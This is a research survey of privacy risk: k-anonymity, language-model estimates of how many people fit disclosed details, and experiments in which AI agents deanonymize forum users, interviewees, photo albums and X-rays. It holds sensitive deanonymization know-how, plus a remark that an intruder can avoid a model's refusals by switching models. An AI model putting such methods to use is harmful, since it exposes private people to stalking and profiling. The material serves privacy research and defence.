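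In the larger of the two census files, Ganta and colleagues found an average group size of 45 at k = 10. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised the average to about 450, and t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to almost 1,300. The intersection attack still worked against both, because two lists of varied values can share just one value. Neither method stops downcoding, since both reduce to plain k-anonymity when every column is a quasi-identifier.

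Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, recommend probabilistic k-anonymity, which requires only that an intruder's chance of correctly linking any outside record to its row is at most 1/k. The rows needn't be identical. A publisher can achieve this by forming clusters of at least k similar records and randomly shuffling the quasi-identifiers within each cluster. Nobody can undo the shuffle by reasoning about minimal generalisation. It wouldn't help Nadia, though, because the clinic could shuffle ages and postcodes among three women with diabetes without hiding that they all have it.

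### Estimating k from a text

These methods all assume that the publisher has the whole table and can count the rows. Someone about to post a photo of their kitchen has no such table, so finding out whether a few visible details single out one person requires estimating how many people in the population share them.

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a method called BRANCH that does this for text. It uses a language model to estimate k, which here means the number of people in the world who fit everything the writer has disclosed. If the disclosed facts are X₁ to Xⱼ and the population is n, then

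k = n × P(X₁, …, Xⱼ).

Nobody publishes the probability of a whole combination, so BRANCH breaks it into a chain:

P(X₁, X₂, X₃) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ given X₁) × P(X₃ given X₁ and X₂).

The language model selects the facts for which statistics might exist and orders them so that the statistics are easier to find. The share of technology workers who are women is easier to find than the share of women who work in technology. For each fact, the model then picks out the earlier facts that affect it and drops the rest. In the paper's example of a mother who works in technology and owns her home, the model ignores home ownership when it estimates how many of the town's technology workers are mothers. It writes a question about each fact and the earlier facts it kept, answers the question from what it learned in training, and simplifies questions it has low confidence in. Finally, a program multiplies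 the answers.

To test this, the researchers assembled 220 documents, made up of 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones, and 40 conversations between users and chatbots. Annotators worked out a reference value of k for each document by looking up the statistics and building the chain by hand, usually in more than one order. The values ranged from 1 to about 56 million. The annotators also tried their method on 100 groups of known size, such as the government workers in a city, and were off by 22% on average. That is good accuracy, but groups that appear in a census are easier to count than people who share a combination of personal details, such as two knee injuries and a problem with a landlord.

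The best version of BRANCH, using OpenAI's o3-mini, estimated k to within a factor of five of the reference value for 72.6% of the 106 test documents. If the reference value was 500, any answer from 100 to 2,500 counted as a success. The same model reasoning step by step without BRANCH succeeded 59% of the time. BRANCH's success rate was 40% within a factor of two and 81% within a factor of ten. A second human annotator came within a factor of five of the first 79% of the time, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the task itself.

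In the test, the models received a list of the facts each text disclosed. Without that list, GPT-4o's success rate with ordinary step-by-step reasoning dropped by at least five points, to about 50%. Anyone who starts from a photo has to extract the facts first. Web search barely improved the estimates. For 71% of BRANCH's questions, the first ten search results contained no relevant evidence, so the model's guess may be the only figure available.

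Variation between runs gives some warning of these errors. When Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4o with BRANCH five times on each Reddit test post, it succeeded on 86% of posts where its answers varied little and on 49% where they varied a lot. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) adapted a simpler version of BRANCH to chatbot queries. They caution that nobody has calibrated their estimates against real population statistics.

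A value of k = 1 means that someone who already knows the relevant facts about the poster, such as a close friend, could recognise them as the only person who fits. Zheng and colleagues warn against taking it to mean that anyone online could identify the poster. Most of those facts are in no public database. The estimate is the number of people who fit the post, assuming the viewer knows the relevant facts about all of them.

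### Counting the people who fit the kitchen photo

The photo shows a regional supermarket bag, a hospital lanyard and a school calendar. Suppose the bag and lanyard place the person who posted it in a particular town, and the town has these invented statistics.

| Fact | Share | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult living in the town | | 60,000 |
| Works at the hospital | 3% | 1,800 |
| Has a child at primary school | 20% of those | 360 |
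| The child attends this school | 1 in 12 | 30 |

So k is about 30. A publisher who required groups of at least five or ten would consider that safe, and these objects alone don't single anyone out.

The last step assumes that hospital workers' children are spread evenly over the twelve schools. If the school is next to the hospital and takes a third of these children, k is 120. If it is on the far side of town and takes one in sixty, k is 6. The estimate for the same photo differs by a factor of twenty because where a parent works affects which school the child attends.

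The 20% in the table is also a figure for hospital staff. Suppose only 12% of the town's adults have a child at primary school, because many are retired. An analyst who treated the facts as independent would use 12% and get 18 people instead of 30. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model estimated a 10% rate of social anxiety for someone who had disclosed being autistic, when the rate among autistic people is about 50%. When they made BRANCH treat all facts as independent, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 67% to 55%. Li and colleagues regard this error as tolerable because it often makes k too low, overstating the risk. That holds when the facts tend to go together, but in the example of the school across town, assuming independence understates the risk by giving 30 when only 6 people fit.

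The caption, "finally off nights", narrows the group much further. If one in fifty of these hospital workers has just stopped working nights, k falls to 0.6. An expected count below one means that most combinations this specific fit nobody. The poster does fit, however, and the formula used earlier for birthdays, (1 − p)^(n−1) with p = 0.6/60,000 and n = 60,000, gives about a 55% chance that nobody else does. A few details can therefore single out one person, but here that requires the caption the poster chose to write, the objects they overlooked, and a figure for recent shift changes that only the hospital is likely to have.

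These counts assume that every clue has been read correctly. If the lanyard belongs to the poster's partner, the poster may not be among the thirty.

Some of the clinic table's failures apply to posts too. All thirty people who fit the post have a child at the same school, so an intruder who knows whose account it is and wants to find the child doesn't need to pick one person out of the thirty, just as Nadia's colleague didn't need to find her row. Each later post shortens the list, as the second hospital's file did. Zheng and colleagues studied documents with at most about ten disclosures each and left whole posting histories to future work.

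### Grading an image by what it combines

In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) score the severity of the combined details in an image, rather than counting the people who fit them. They sort details into four levels. Level 1 covers details that identify a person directly, such as a recognisable face or a passport number. Level 2 includes names and medical diagnoses. Level 3 covers details that become risky in combination, such as age, occupation and city, and level 4 covers mostly harmless context, such as the inside of a home. They applied the scheme to 6,736 images, using two AI models to check each one for 22 attributes.

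The score adds 330 points for each level-1 attribute, 30 for level 2, 5 for level 3 and 1 for level 4. A formula then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate band for each level. Suppose the kitchen photo shows a location and suggests the poster's age, both at level 3, and the calendar counts as an ordinary document at level 4. The total is 11 points. An image whose highest-scoring attribute is at level 3 can have between 5 and 29 points, so 11 is a quarter of the way up. The formula takes the square root of a quarter, which is one half, so the photo's score is halfway through the level-3 band of 0.292 to 0.514, at 0.40.

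When the researchers asked leading models to rate the images without explaining the scheme, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were too low by an average of 0.17 and GPT-5.2's by 0.20. The underrated images included some whose details were risky only in combination. Explaining the four levels removed most of the bias. However, the researchers calculated the correct scores with their own formula, so the test measures agreement with the scheme and provides little evidence about whether anyone could find the people in the photos.

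The scheme can also rank photos very differently from a count of the people who fit them. Tsaprazlis and colleagues chose the weights so that no number of level-3 and level-4 details can outrank a single level-2 detail, and level 2 includes first names. A photo of a mug printed with "Emma" therefore scores 0.514, well above the kitchen, although many thousands of people are named Emma and perhaps thirty fit the kitchen. Part of this difference is deliberate, because the score also reflects how sensitive a detail is. But the researchers acknowledge that all attributes within a level count equally, even though some identify people far better than others and some combinations are especially revealing. For example, a hospital's name and a country's flag would each count as a location clue worth five points.

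## Linking posts and photographs to a person

The objects in the kitchen photo fit about thirty people, and the caption may narrow that to one, but an intruder still needs a source that gives that person's name. Finding such a source from someone's posts used to mean reading months of comments, deciding which details mattered and searching for them on scattered web pages. This could take hours per account, and few accounts were worth the effort.

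Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used large language models to identify anonymous people online in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They based their four-stage method on the Netflix Prize attack.

| Stage | Netflix Prize attack | Version with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Unnecessary, since the ratings were already in columns | A model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile covering things like job, town and interests |
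| Search | Scores every record, giving rare films more weight | Software turns each profile into a list of numbers and finds the profiles with the most similar numbers |
| Reason | None, since the top score wins | A model reads the closest 15 to 100 profiles and picks the likeliest |
| Calibrate | Reports a match only if the best score is far ahead of the second best | Reports a match only if a model rates it as convincing enough |

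Once the profiles exist, software can compare tens of thousands of them with little computation, and a slower, more capable model has to read only a shortlist. That model can use details that a score doesn't capture. In an invented example from the paper, someone rates a film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave the film 8 for its visuals, and another gave it 6 and praised the same actor in the same scene. Both ratings are one point away, so they don't distinguish the candidates, but the model picks the one who mentioned the fight.

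Calibration determines how cautious the attack is. Precision is the share of the attack's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people it identifies. An intruder who wants higher precision must answer only when a match looks very good, and so will find fewer people.

### Tests on forum accounts

Before testing the stages separately, Lermen and colleagues let an AI agent with web search choose its own way to identify people from their posts. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which gave their real names, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model removed names, links, usernames and distinctive project names from a summary of each user's posts, but left in employers, universities and hobbies. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so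 90% of the names it gave were correct. It declined to name nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or between $1.50 and $6 per correct name.

On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many of the advice seekers wrote about software in general and never mentioned an employer or a project, so the agent had little to search for.

The next test used the four stages to match accounts in the opposite direction. For each of 987 people, the attack started from a named LinkedIn profile, as a stalker might, and searched for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

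| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix Prize attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning therefore helps most when the intruder can tolerate very few errors. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the same pool and precision, without explaining the difference.) The adapted Netflix attack is a weak baseline here because it reduces each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and discards most of what people wrote.

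The task gets harder only slowly as the pool of accounts grows. At 90% precision, the full attack found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. If the trend continued, recall would be 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, although nobody has tested pools of that size. The slow decline is consistent with Narayanan and Shmatikov's proof that an intruder needs only one more known fact when a file doubles in size.

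How much a person shares has a larger effect. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the main film forum with the same users' posts in smaller specialist ones, using only the films, opinions and dates. At 99% precision they matched 2.8% of users, while the Netflix method matched none. At 90% precision they matched 8.5% of users overall, but the rate rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

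These rates are well below the 99% of Netflix records that the original attack singled out, but that test took the intruder's knowledge from the file itself. The Reddit users had written two sets of film descriptions, in different words and for different readers, and for nearly half of the users the two sets had only one film in common. An intruder comparing a photo with a staff page has the same difficulty, since the two sources may share only one or two facts.

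In all these tests, the pool was certain to contain the right account, but real intruders often don't know whether it does. In a further experiment, which split users' Reddit histories into earlier and later halves, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 users who had no match. From this they estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version of the attack could find 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The estimate is much weaker than it sounds, because an experiment with 5,000 unmatched users can't measure an error rate as low as the one it requires. In ten million searches, 1,000 people would have a match and the attack would find 90 of them, so 90% precision would allow only ten wrong answers, or one per million searches.

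### Users who had already named themselves

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly connected the account to their own name. People who do that have little reason to avoid mentioning their employer or home town, so even with the link removed, their posts differ from those of someone who was hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, and that their recall figures may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for ordinary accounts. If so, a cautious attack on those accounts would identify fewer people, but the names it gave would usually be right.

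The conclusion doesn't follow, because precision depends on the number of right answers as well as the number of wrong ones. Suppose the agent had faced 338 users who were more guarded, made the same 25 errors and correctly identified only 23 people, a tenth as many as it did. Its precision would have been 48% instead of 90%. It might have made fewer errors by declining to answer more often when profiles were thin, but the tests don't show that it would.

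The Reddit tests avoid this problem by splitting one person's posts in two, but two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles their secret one.

Some evidence does come from people whose identities were meant to stay private. The AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. It gave eleven names, and the researchers judged nine of them (7% of the 125) to be right, though they couldn't confirm this. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews in the wider collection, mostly with non-scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. The two teams used different models, and one interview reveals less than years of comments,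 but these figures are probably a better guide to what happens to people who haven't advertised who they are.

### Finding the named source

With so few confirmed answers, Wen and Li couldn't tell why attacks failed. So they wrote 822 synthetic interviews, each based on the web pages of a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. They tested 15 configurations of AI models, and the best five identified between 47% and 48% of the people.

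Most failures happened because the models' searches didn't find a named source with the same facts as the interview. When the right name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Wen and Li had chosen people with informative web pages, so the search would presumably fail more often for the general public.

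Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which anyone can download, named between 15% and 28% of the people without a search, using what they had learned in training. An intruder has to obtain a voter list separately, but these models already contain some of the auxiliary information. Lermen and colleagues had argued that memory couldn't fully explain their own results, because their attack improved when the models reasoned for longer.

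Removing the obvious names from a text does little to prevent the search. Wen and Li used standard software to mask people, places and organisations in 143 of the interviews that at least one model had previously solved. At least one model still named the right person in 85% of them. A job description combined with a project and a time period was often enough to identify someone, though the software recognised none of these details as names.

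The same text can thus protect its subject from one intruder but not from another. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) measure this exposure by making a shortlist of candidates for each text. They first run an attack on texts whose subjects they know and record how far down the attacker's ranking the right person appears. With 100 such texts and a target of 95%, they use the 96th smallest of these values as a cutoff. The shortlist for a new text contains every candidate within that cutoff. If the new texts resemble the old ones and the right person is among the candidates, at least 95% of shortlists should include that person.

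The length of the shortlist resembles k in k-anonymity, but it applies to one specific intruder. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 1,268 court records. When the intruder had only basic metadata about each case, the typical shortlist contained all 1,268 candidates. In the better protected version, keywords from each case reduced it to four, and the case text reduced it to one. Only the intruder's information changed between these tests.

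In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) found a similar difference in court judgments with masked details. A small reasoning model exactly recovered 15% of the details when it could consult general background documents, and 57% when it could consult the original judgments.

A colleague at the hospital might be able to narrow the kitchen photo down to one person, while a stranger using a search engine might find no candidates, because no web page lists who has just finished working nights.

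### From text to images

All the evidence discussed so far comes from text. With a photo, misreading a clue can also lead the intruder to search for the wrong thing. The available image studies each test part of the problem, but none of those described here is a large test in which an intruder has to find a stranger's name from incidental details in ordinary photos, without faces or documents.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tests whether models can tell which pieces of information belong to the same person. The researchers invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each. The material includes faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel details. The questions include whether two images show the same person and whose record a private fact belongs to. Some require a chain of steps, for example from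 a face to a location and then to an identity.

Sun and colleagues evaluated more than 50 models across the benchmark, but fewer on these linking tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the highest overall score on the linking tasks, at 0.87 out of 1. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, mainly because it refused 45% of the questions. It answered 91% of the rest correctly. A low score can therefore reflect a model's safety training, which an intruder can avoid by choosing another model.

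The benchmark supplied the named source, so the models never had to search for one. This is like joining a hospital file to a voter list when someone has already provided both. The models could have relied largely on a matching face or a name on a document to make the link. Sun and colleagues excluded searches of outside databases from the test. Their results show that models can combine clues across images, but not how often a model could name someone from a photo of a kitchen.

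### Naming the people in an album

Sometimes a person's own photos contain both the face and the name. One picture might show a restaurant booking for "Darius", and another, taken months later, a man beside a birthday card with the same name. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could make such connections in the albums of 50 fictional people, which contained 36,659 photos in all. Each album covered one to two years. The systems had to establish facts about the album's owner and name the people who kept appearing. They worked from captions, transcribed text, dates, rough locations and labels showing which faces belonged to the same person, without seeing the pictures themselves.

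Naming people proved difficult. On a measure that combines how many people a system discovered with how many of those it attached to the right face, the researchers' own system scored 0.48 out of 1 with GPT-5.4 and 0.56 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the hardest cases, where the clues were spread over separate events or months, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.38.

When Yan and colleagues removed either the faces or the text, the GPT-5.4 version could not name anyone. Without the faces, it still recovered about 60% of the facts about the album's owner. A model can therefore infer a good deal about a person's life from photos without being able to identify the people in them.

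Real albums offer less evidence than synthetic ones. Yan and colleagues had ten volunteers each inspect 200 of their own photos, and the typical volunteer found readable text in 17% of them, compared with 82% in the synthetic albums. The typical volunteer also considered only 21% of the photos fit to share publicly. Someone looking at a public account would therefore miss much of the evidence that these systems had.

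### Matching X-rays to reports

*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, using medical data. It assumes that a hospital publishes chest X-rays without names but restricts the written reports. An intruder has obtained a collection of reports and wants to match each X-ray to its report. A model converts the images and reports into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The intruder keeps the 100 matches with the widest gap in similarity between the best report and the second best, much as the Netflix attack did.

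The attack worked best on a dataset with 24,587 sets of reports and images. Using the model alone, the intruder was right about 2% of the time on the 100 chosen X-rays. Using only the patient's sex, five-year age band and the angle of the X-ray, and guessing on the X-rays with the fewest matching reports, the intruder was right 25% of the time. Filtering by those attributes first and then using the model raised this to 68%. The typical X-ray still had 327 possible reports after filtering, so these quasi-identifiers couldn't identify the right report on their own, but they removed enough wrong candidates for the model to be useful.

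The 68% success rate applies to 100 chosen images out of 25,728. An intruder who answered for every image would have been right about 6% of the time. Success on the chosen 100 fell to 37% when the researchers searched a collection of 123,100 studies, and to 41% when 5% of the values in each attribute were wrong.

In the Netflix attack, the gap between the best and second-best candidates could be used to detect when the right one was missing. For the X-rays, the gap was just as wide when the correct report was missing as when it was present. The Netflix safeguard therefore can't be assumed to work when the scores come from an image model.

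A correct match gives the intruder a report, but they still need a name. The task was also easier than linking a kitchen photo to a hospital staff page, because an X-ray and its report describe the same chest. The photo and the staff page describe different parts of someone's life and may have only the employer in common.

### Faces

An intruder who has a photo of someone's face can identify them with little reasoning from other clues. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) used off-the-shelf software to compare photos of strangers with public photos on a social network. In one experiment they identified people who used pseudonyms on a dating site, and in another they identified people in a public space. In a third, they combined face recognition with other data to infer strangers' interests and Social Security numbers.

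Face recognition improved between 1997 and 2010. In tests that allowed the software to accept one wrong face in 1,000, the best system failed to recognise the right face 54% of the time in 1997 and 0.3% of the time in 2010, according to Acquisti and colleagues.

Those figures are for comparing two faces. Searching a large collection is harder because every extra face adds another chance of a false match. At one error per 1,000 comparisons, a search through 1.6 million faces would produce about 1,600 wrong matches. According to Communications of the ACM, the US standards agency NIST tested a search of that size on police mug shots in 2010, and the best commercial software found the right person 93% of the time. Mug shots are taken from the front in good light, so a holiday snapshot would have been harder to match.

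Companies have since sold face search as a service. PimEyes lets members of the public upload a photo of a face and find web pages that show similar faces, and Clearview AI has sold a comparable tool to police forces. These searches can identify a person only if a page shows their face with their name, or with something that leads to it. Otherwise, the intruder gets at most a few more unnamed photos.

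The kitchen photo has nobody in it, so the intruder can't use it for a face search. But if the same account includes one clear selfie, and the hospital's website has a staff portrait, the intruder could match the two and get the name without working out what the lanyard means or how many families use the school. The intruder could then use the details in the kitchen to learn more about a person they had already named.

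## Attribute disclosure and ordinary statistical inference

An intruder who knows whose kitchen is in a photo may guess correctly that the owner sleeps badly. The guess may be based on something in the photo, or only on the knowledge that many people sleep badly. Whether it counts as a disclosure depends on what the intruder could have inferred without the photo.

### Dalenius's ideal

Under Dalenius's 1977 standard, nobody should be able to learn anything new about an individual from a release. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can guarantee this. In their example, a person's exact height is private. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an intruder knows that a woman called Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The intruder can calculate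 her height from the published average, even if she isn't Lithuanian and isn't in the database.

The proof generalizes this. Suppose the secret is that someone weighs 71 kilograms, and an agency is about to publish a count whose last two digits, 17, the intruder can't predict. A helper who knows both numbers adds them, dropping the hundreds if the sum passes 99, and gives the intruder the result, 88. On its own, 88 fits every two-digit weight equally well. When the table comes out, the intruder subtracts 17 and has the weight. Any release from which readers learn something unpredictable can be used this way to reveal a secret. Blurring the figures doesn't prevent it, because the helper can use an error-correcting code that lets the intruder recover the secret from any close approximation of them.

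Dwork and Naor admit that this intruder is "arguably contrived", and they warn against giving up on disclosure control because of the result. But photographs often contain information like the remark about Terry Gross. A snapshot of two people standing side by side shows the difference in their heights, so anyone who can look up one height can estimate the other.

### What differential privacy promises the smoker

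The studies that revealed the cancer risk of Mr. S, a smoker, also fail Dalenius's standard, although they involved no helper and he took no part in them. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) separates two sources of harm to such a person. The finding may raise his insurance premiums, and would do so whether or not he took part, though it may also help him by persuading him to quit. Any further harm would have to come from his own record being in the data, and differential privacy limits only this kind.

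The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ by at most one person's record. A randomised procedure K, which turns a database into a published output, gives ε-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

The limit works in both directions, since either database can be D. The probabilities come from random choices within the procedure, usually noise that the publisher adds to the results.

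Suppose Mr. S does join a study, and an insurer will consult the published results before deciding whether to cover him. If the chance of refusal would be 20% without his record, then at ε = 0.1 his record can raise it to about 22% at most, because exp(0.1) is about 1.105. At ε = 1 the maximum is 54%. The protection is weaker for a group than for one person, and it weakens with each release. For a family of four at ε = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.4), or about 1.5, and ten releases at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 1. Dwork describes the choice of ε as a social question.

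One person's record changes a simple count by at most one. A standard method at ε = 0.1 adds random noise that shifts the count up or down by about ten on average. That would obscure a count of three smokers in a village but hardly affect a count of 8,000 in a national study. The national study could therefore still support the conclusion that smoking causes cancer, as the method's designers intended.

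So differential privacy does not promise Mr. S, a smoker, that his insurer will learn nothing about him. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) accept that people know more about him after the study than before it, but hold that nobody leaked his information. They do consider it a breach to subtract one count from another to learn whether a particular man has the sickle cell trait, because that answer comes from his own record.

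### Subtracting what anyone could have guessed

This suggests a way to measure how much any data contributed to a guess about a person:

gain = accuracy with the data − accuracy of the best guess without the data.

The second term is the imputation baseline. The name comes from survey work, where statisticians impute (fill in) answers that respondents left blank. The crudest baseline always guesses the most common answer. A better one uses everything the intruder already knows. If v is the set of known facts and t is a possible value of the private attribute, it chooses the t with the highest Pr[t given v]. For example, an intruder who knows that the poster is a 60-year-old man should use the rates for 60-year-old men.

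Suppose 75% of people who post kitchen photos are women, and a model correctly guesses the sex of 80% of the people who post them. The photos have added five percentage points of accuracy, because the intruder could have been right 75% of the time by always answering "woman". A fair test would also ask the model the same question with the same background facts but without the photo, a baseline that the PRISM benchmark lacks.

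Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that earlier machine learning research had overlooked the comparison between these attacks and imputation. In the attacks they studied, an intruder has incomplete records of people whose data trained a model and uses the model to infer a missing attribute, typically by trying each possible value and checking how the model's answer changes. They tested the attacks on models trained with US census records and Texas hospital records, and compared the results with imputation by someone who had similar sample data but no access to the model.

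The earlier attacks did badly. In the hospital data, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right for 72% of patients, as was imputation, while the three attacks without built-in imputation were right for between 58% and 64%. In the census data, two of the attacks got people's race right 6% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have been right 78% of the time. Jayaraman and Evans improved one attack until it slightly beat imputation, but most of its success came from the imputation they had added.

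Average accuracy can hide something more worrying, the intruder's ability to pick out the few people with an uncommon attribute. In a second test, the intruder had to name the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic in a group of 10,000 hospital patients, 28% of whom were Hispanic. The table gives the share of those 100 who were Hispanic.

| Method | 5,000 sample records | 500 sample records | 50 sample records |
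|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation plus the model's internal workings | 64% | 51% | 50% |

In the last row, the intruder could look inside the neural network and find the ten units whose activity was most closely associated with Hispanic patients. This made almost no difference to an intruder with 5,000 sample records. With only 50 records, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, while the intruder who could see inside the network was right half the time.

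That intruder gained knowledge of the population. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained the model without the 39 or so most exposed patients, about 23 of them were still exposed. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 hardly changed the attack's success, and the attack then worked about as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. These patients were in the same position as Mr. S, because keeping their records out would not have protected them.

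### How much a realistic intruder can guess

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) reply in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that this baseline is too strong, because ideal imputation needs sample data that match the target population in every subgroup, and an outsider is unlikely to have such data. They therefore distinguish ideal imputation from practical imputation, which uses mismatched data. Mehnaz had helped design one of the attacks that Jayaraman and Evans criticised.

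On Adult, a standard file of US census records, two of the older attacks were right 70% and 71% of the time, compared with 74% for ideal imputation and 65% for practical imputation. Kabir and colleagues then developed a way to find the groups for which an attack works best. On roughly the most exposed tenth of the records, the attacks were right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for ideal imputation and 69% for practical imputation. An attack with mediocre average accuracy can therefore be quite reliable for some people, and the intruder can tell who they are.

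Some of the mismatches were severe, however. In one experiment, 52% of people in the training data had the private attribute, but only 10% or 20% of the intruder's sample did. The attacks then outperformed imputation however large the sample was, but an intruder could often correct such a large error by looking up a published statistic. Jayaraman and Evans had also tested small and skewed samples, and they too found that the model helped most when the intruder knew little. The more persuasive experiment in the reply used a sample that was right on average but wrong for particular occupations, an error that is harder to notice. The attacks outperformed practical imputation in three of the five occupations where the private attribute was most closely tied to income.

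The ideal imputation baseline shows whether the data revealed more than a well-informed outsider could have estimated, while the practical one shows what a particular intruder gained. Someone using a multimodal model is probably closer to the ideal baseline for common attributes such as occupation, because the model has already learned a lot about who does which job. This is less likely for unusual combinations of attributes, as the large errors in some of BRANCH's estimates suggest.

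### The census reconstruction dispute

Official statisticians have had a similar argument about the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau used its own published tables to reconstruct individual records, each with a census block (the smallest area in the tables), sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a real one. The Bureau cited this experiment as a reason to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

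The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper asked how many records would have matched by chance. To see why the number could be high, suppose a block has 110 residents, each equally likely to have any of the 150 combinations of 75 ages and two sexes. A combination picked at random matches at least one resident with probability 1 − (149/150)^110, or 52%. Suppose also that 80% of residents, or 88 people, share the same race and ethnicity, and that every made-up record gets those values. A complete match then requires one of the 88 to have the chosen age and sex, which has probability 1 − (149/150)^88, or about 44%. Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation for the whole country gave a match rate of about 41%, close to the Bureau's 46%. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

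Another objection was that an intruder couldn't tell which of the reconstructed records were accurate. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* argues that recent research shows this and several other objections to the experiment to be too optimistic. In a later analysis, the Bureau's researchers reported that an intruder could use the published tables alone to confirm that every record was right in blocks containing 97 million people. Within those blocks, an intruder could infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who were the only ones of their age and sex on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most neighbours.

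This is a much better test than the original 46% figure. Guessing that someone resembles most of their neighbours is always wrong for these people, so that baseline can't explain the result. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the first experiment lacked a control, but the tables did reveal facts about people who differed from those around them.

### A cue for a rare condition

For rare attributes, subtracting the baseline from accuracy can hide what an intruder has learned. Suppose 1% of people have coeliac disease, which means they can't safely eat gluten. A packet of gluten-free flour is visible in the kitchen photos of 60% of people with the disease and 2% of everyone else. The last two figures are invented. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone whose photo shows the flour has the disease:

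P(disease given flour) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.006 / 0.0258 ≈ 23%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 60 of them have the flour in their photos. Of the other 9,900, 198 also have it in their photos, perhaps because they live with someone who has the disease or avoid gluten by choice. So 258 people have the flour in their photos, and 60 of them, or 23%, have the disease.

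A person whose photos show the flour is 23 times as likely to have coeliac disease as a person chosen at random, yet a model that predicts the disease whenever the flour appears is wrong in more than three out of four of those cases. Without the photos, an intruder who predicts "no" for everybody is right for 99% of people. Predicting "yes" whenever the flour appears, and "no" otherwise, is right for 60 people with the disease and 9,702 without it, or 97.6% of 10,000 people. The gain from the photos is therefore −1.4 percentage points. A more careful model would predict "no" even when the flour appears, and its gain would be zero.

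The list of 258 names would still be useful to someone selling gluten-free food. The test in which the intruder had to pick out 100 Hispanic patients measures this usefulness better, because it compares the share of correct names on a shortlist with the share in the population. For the list of 258 names, those shares are 23% and 1%.

The flour is 30 times as common in the photos of people with the disease, so it multiplies the odds by 30, from 1 to 99 up to about 1 to 3.3. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 90%. A gluten-free loaf beside the flour wouldn't raise it that far, because the same shopping habit explains both. A post about a blood test might come closer. The probability also depends on what the intruder already knew. If the poster's mother has the disease and this puts the starting probability at 10%, the flour alone raises it to 77%.

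### Whether a good inference violates privacy

People disagree about whether a guess violates anyone's privacy, even when it clearly beats the baseline. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* states one answer in its title. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 census, gives the main reason for that answer. If violations are judged by comparing what an intruder knew before and after a release, everything the intruder learned counts as one, including the general fact that smoking causes cancer.

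Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, question the assumption behind this view. They point out that sufficiently accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual. Jayaraman and Evans likewise see a privacy risk when a model lets someone make better guesses about a person, whether or not that person's data helped to train it. They observe that the source of the guess makes no difference to someone harmed by it. But they see no added risk if the population pattern is already public, because the intruder could have made the same guess anyway.

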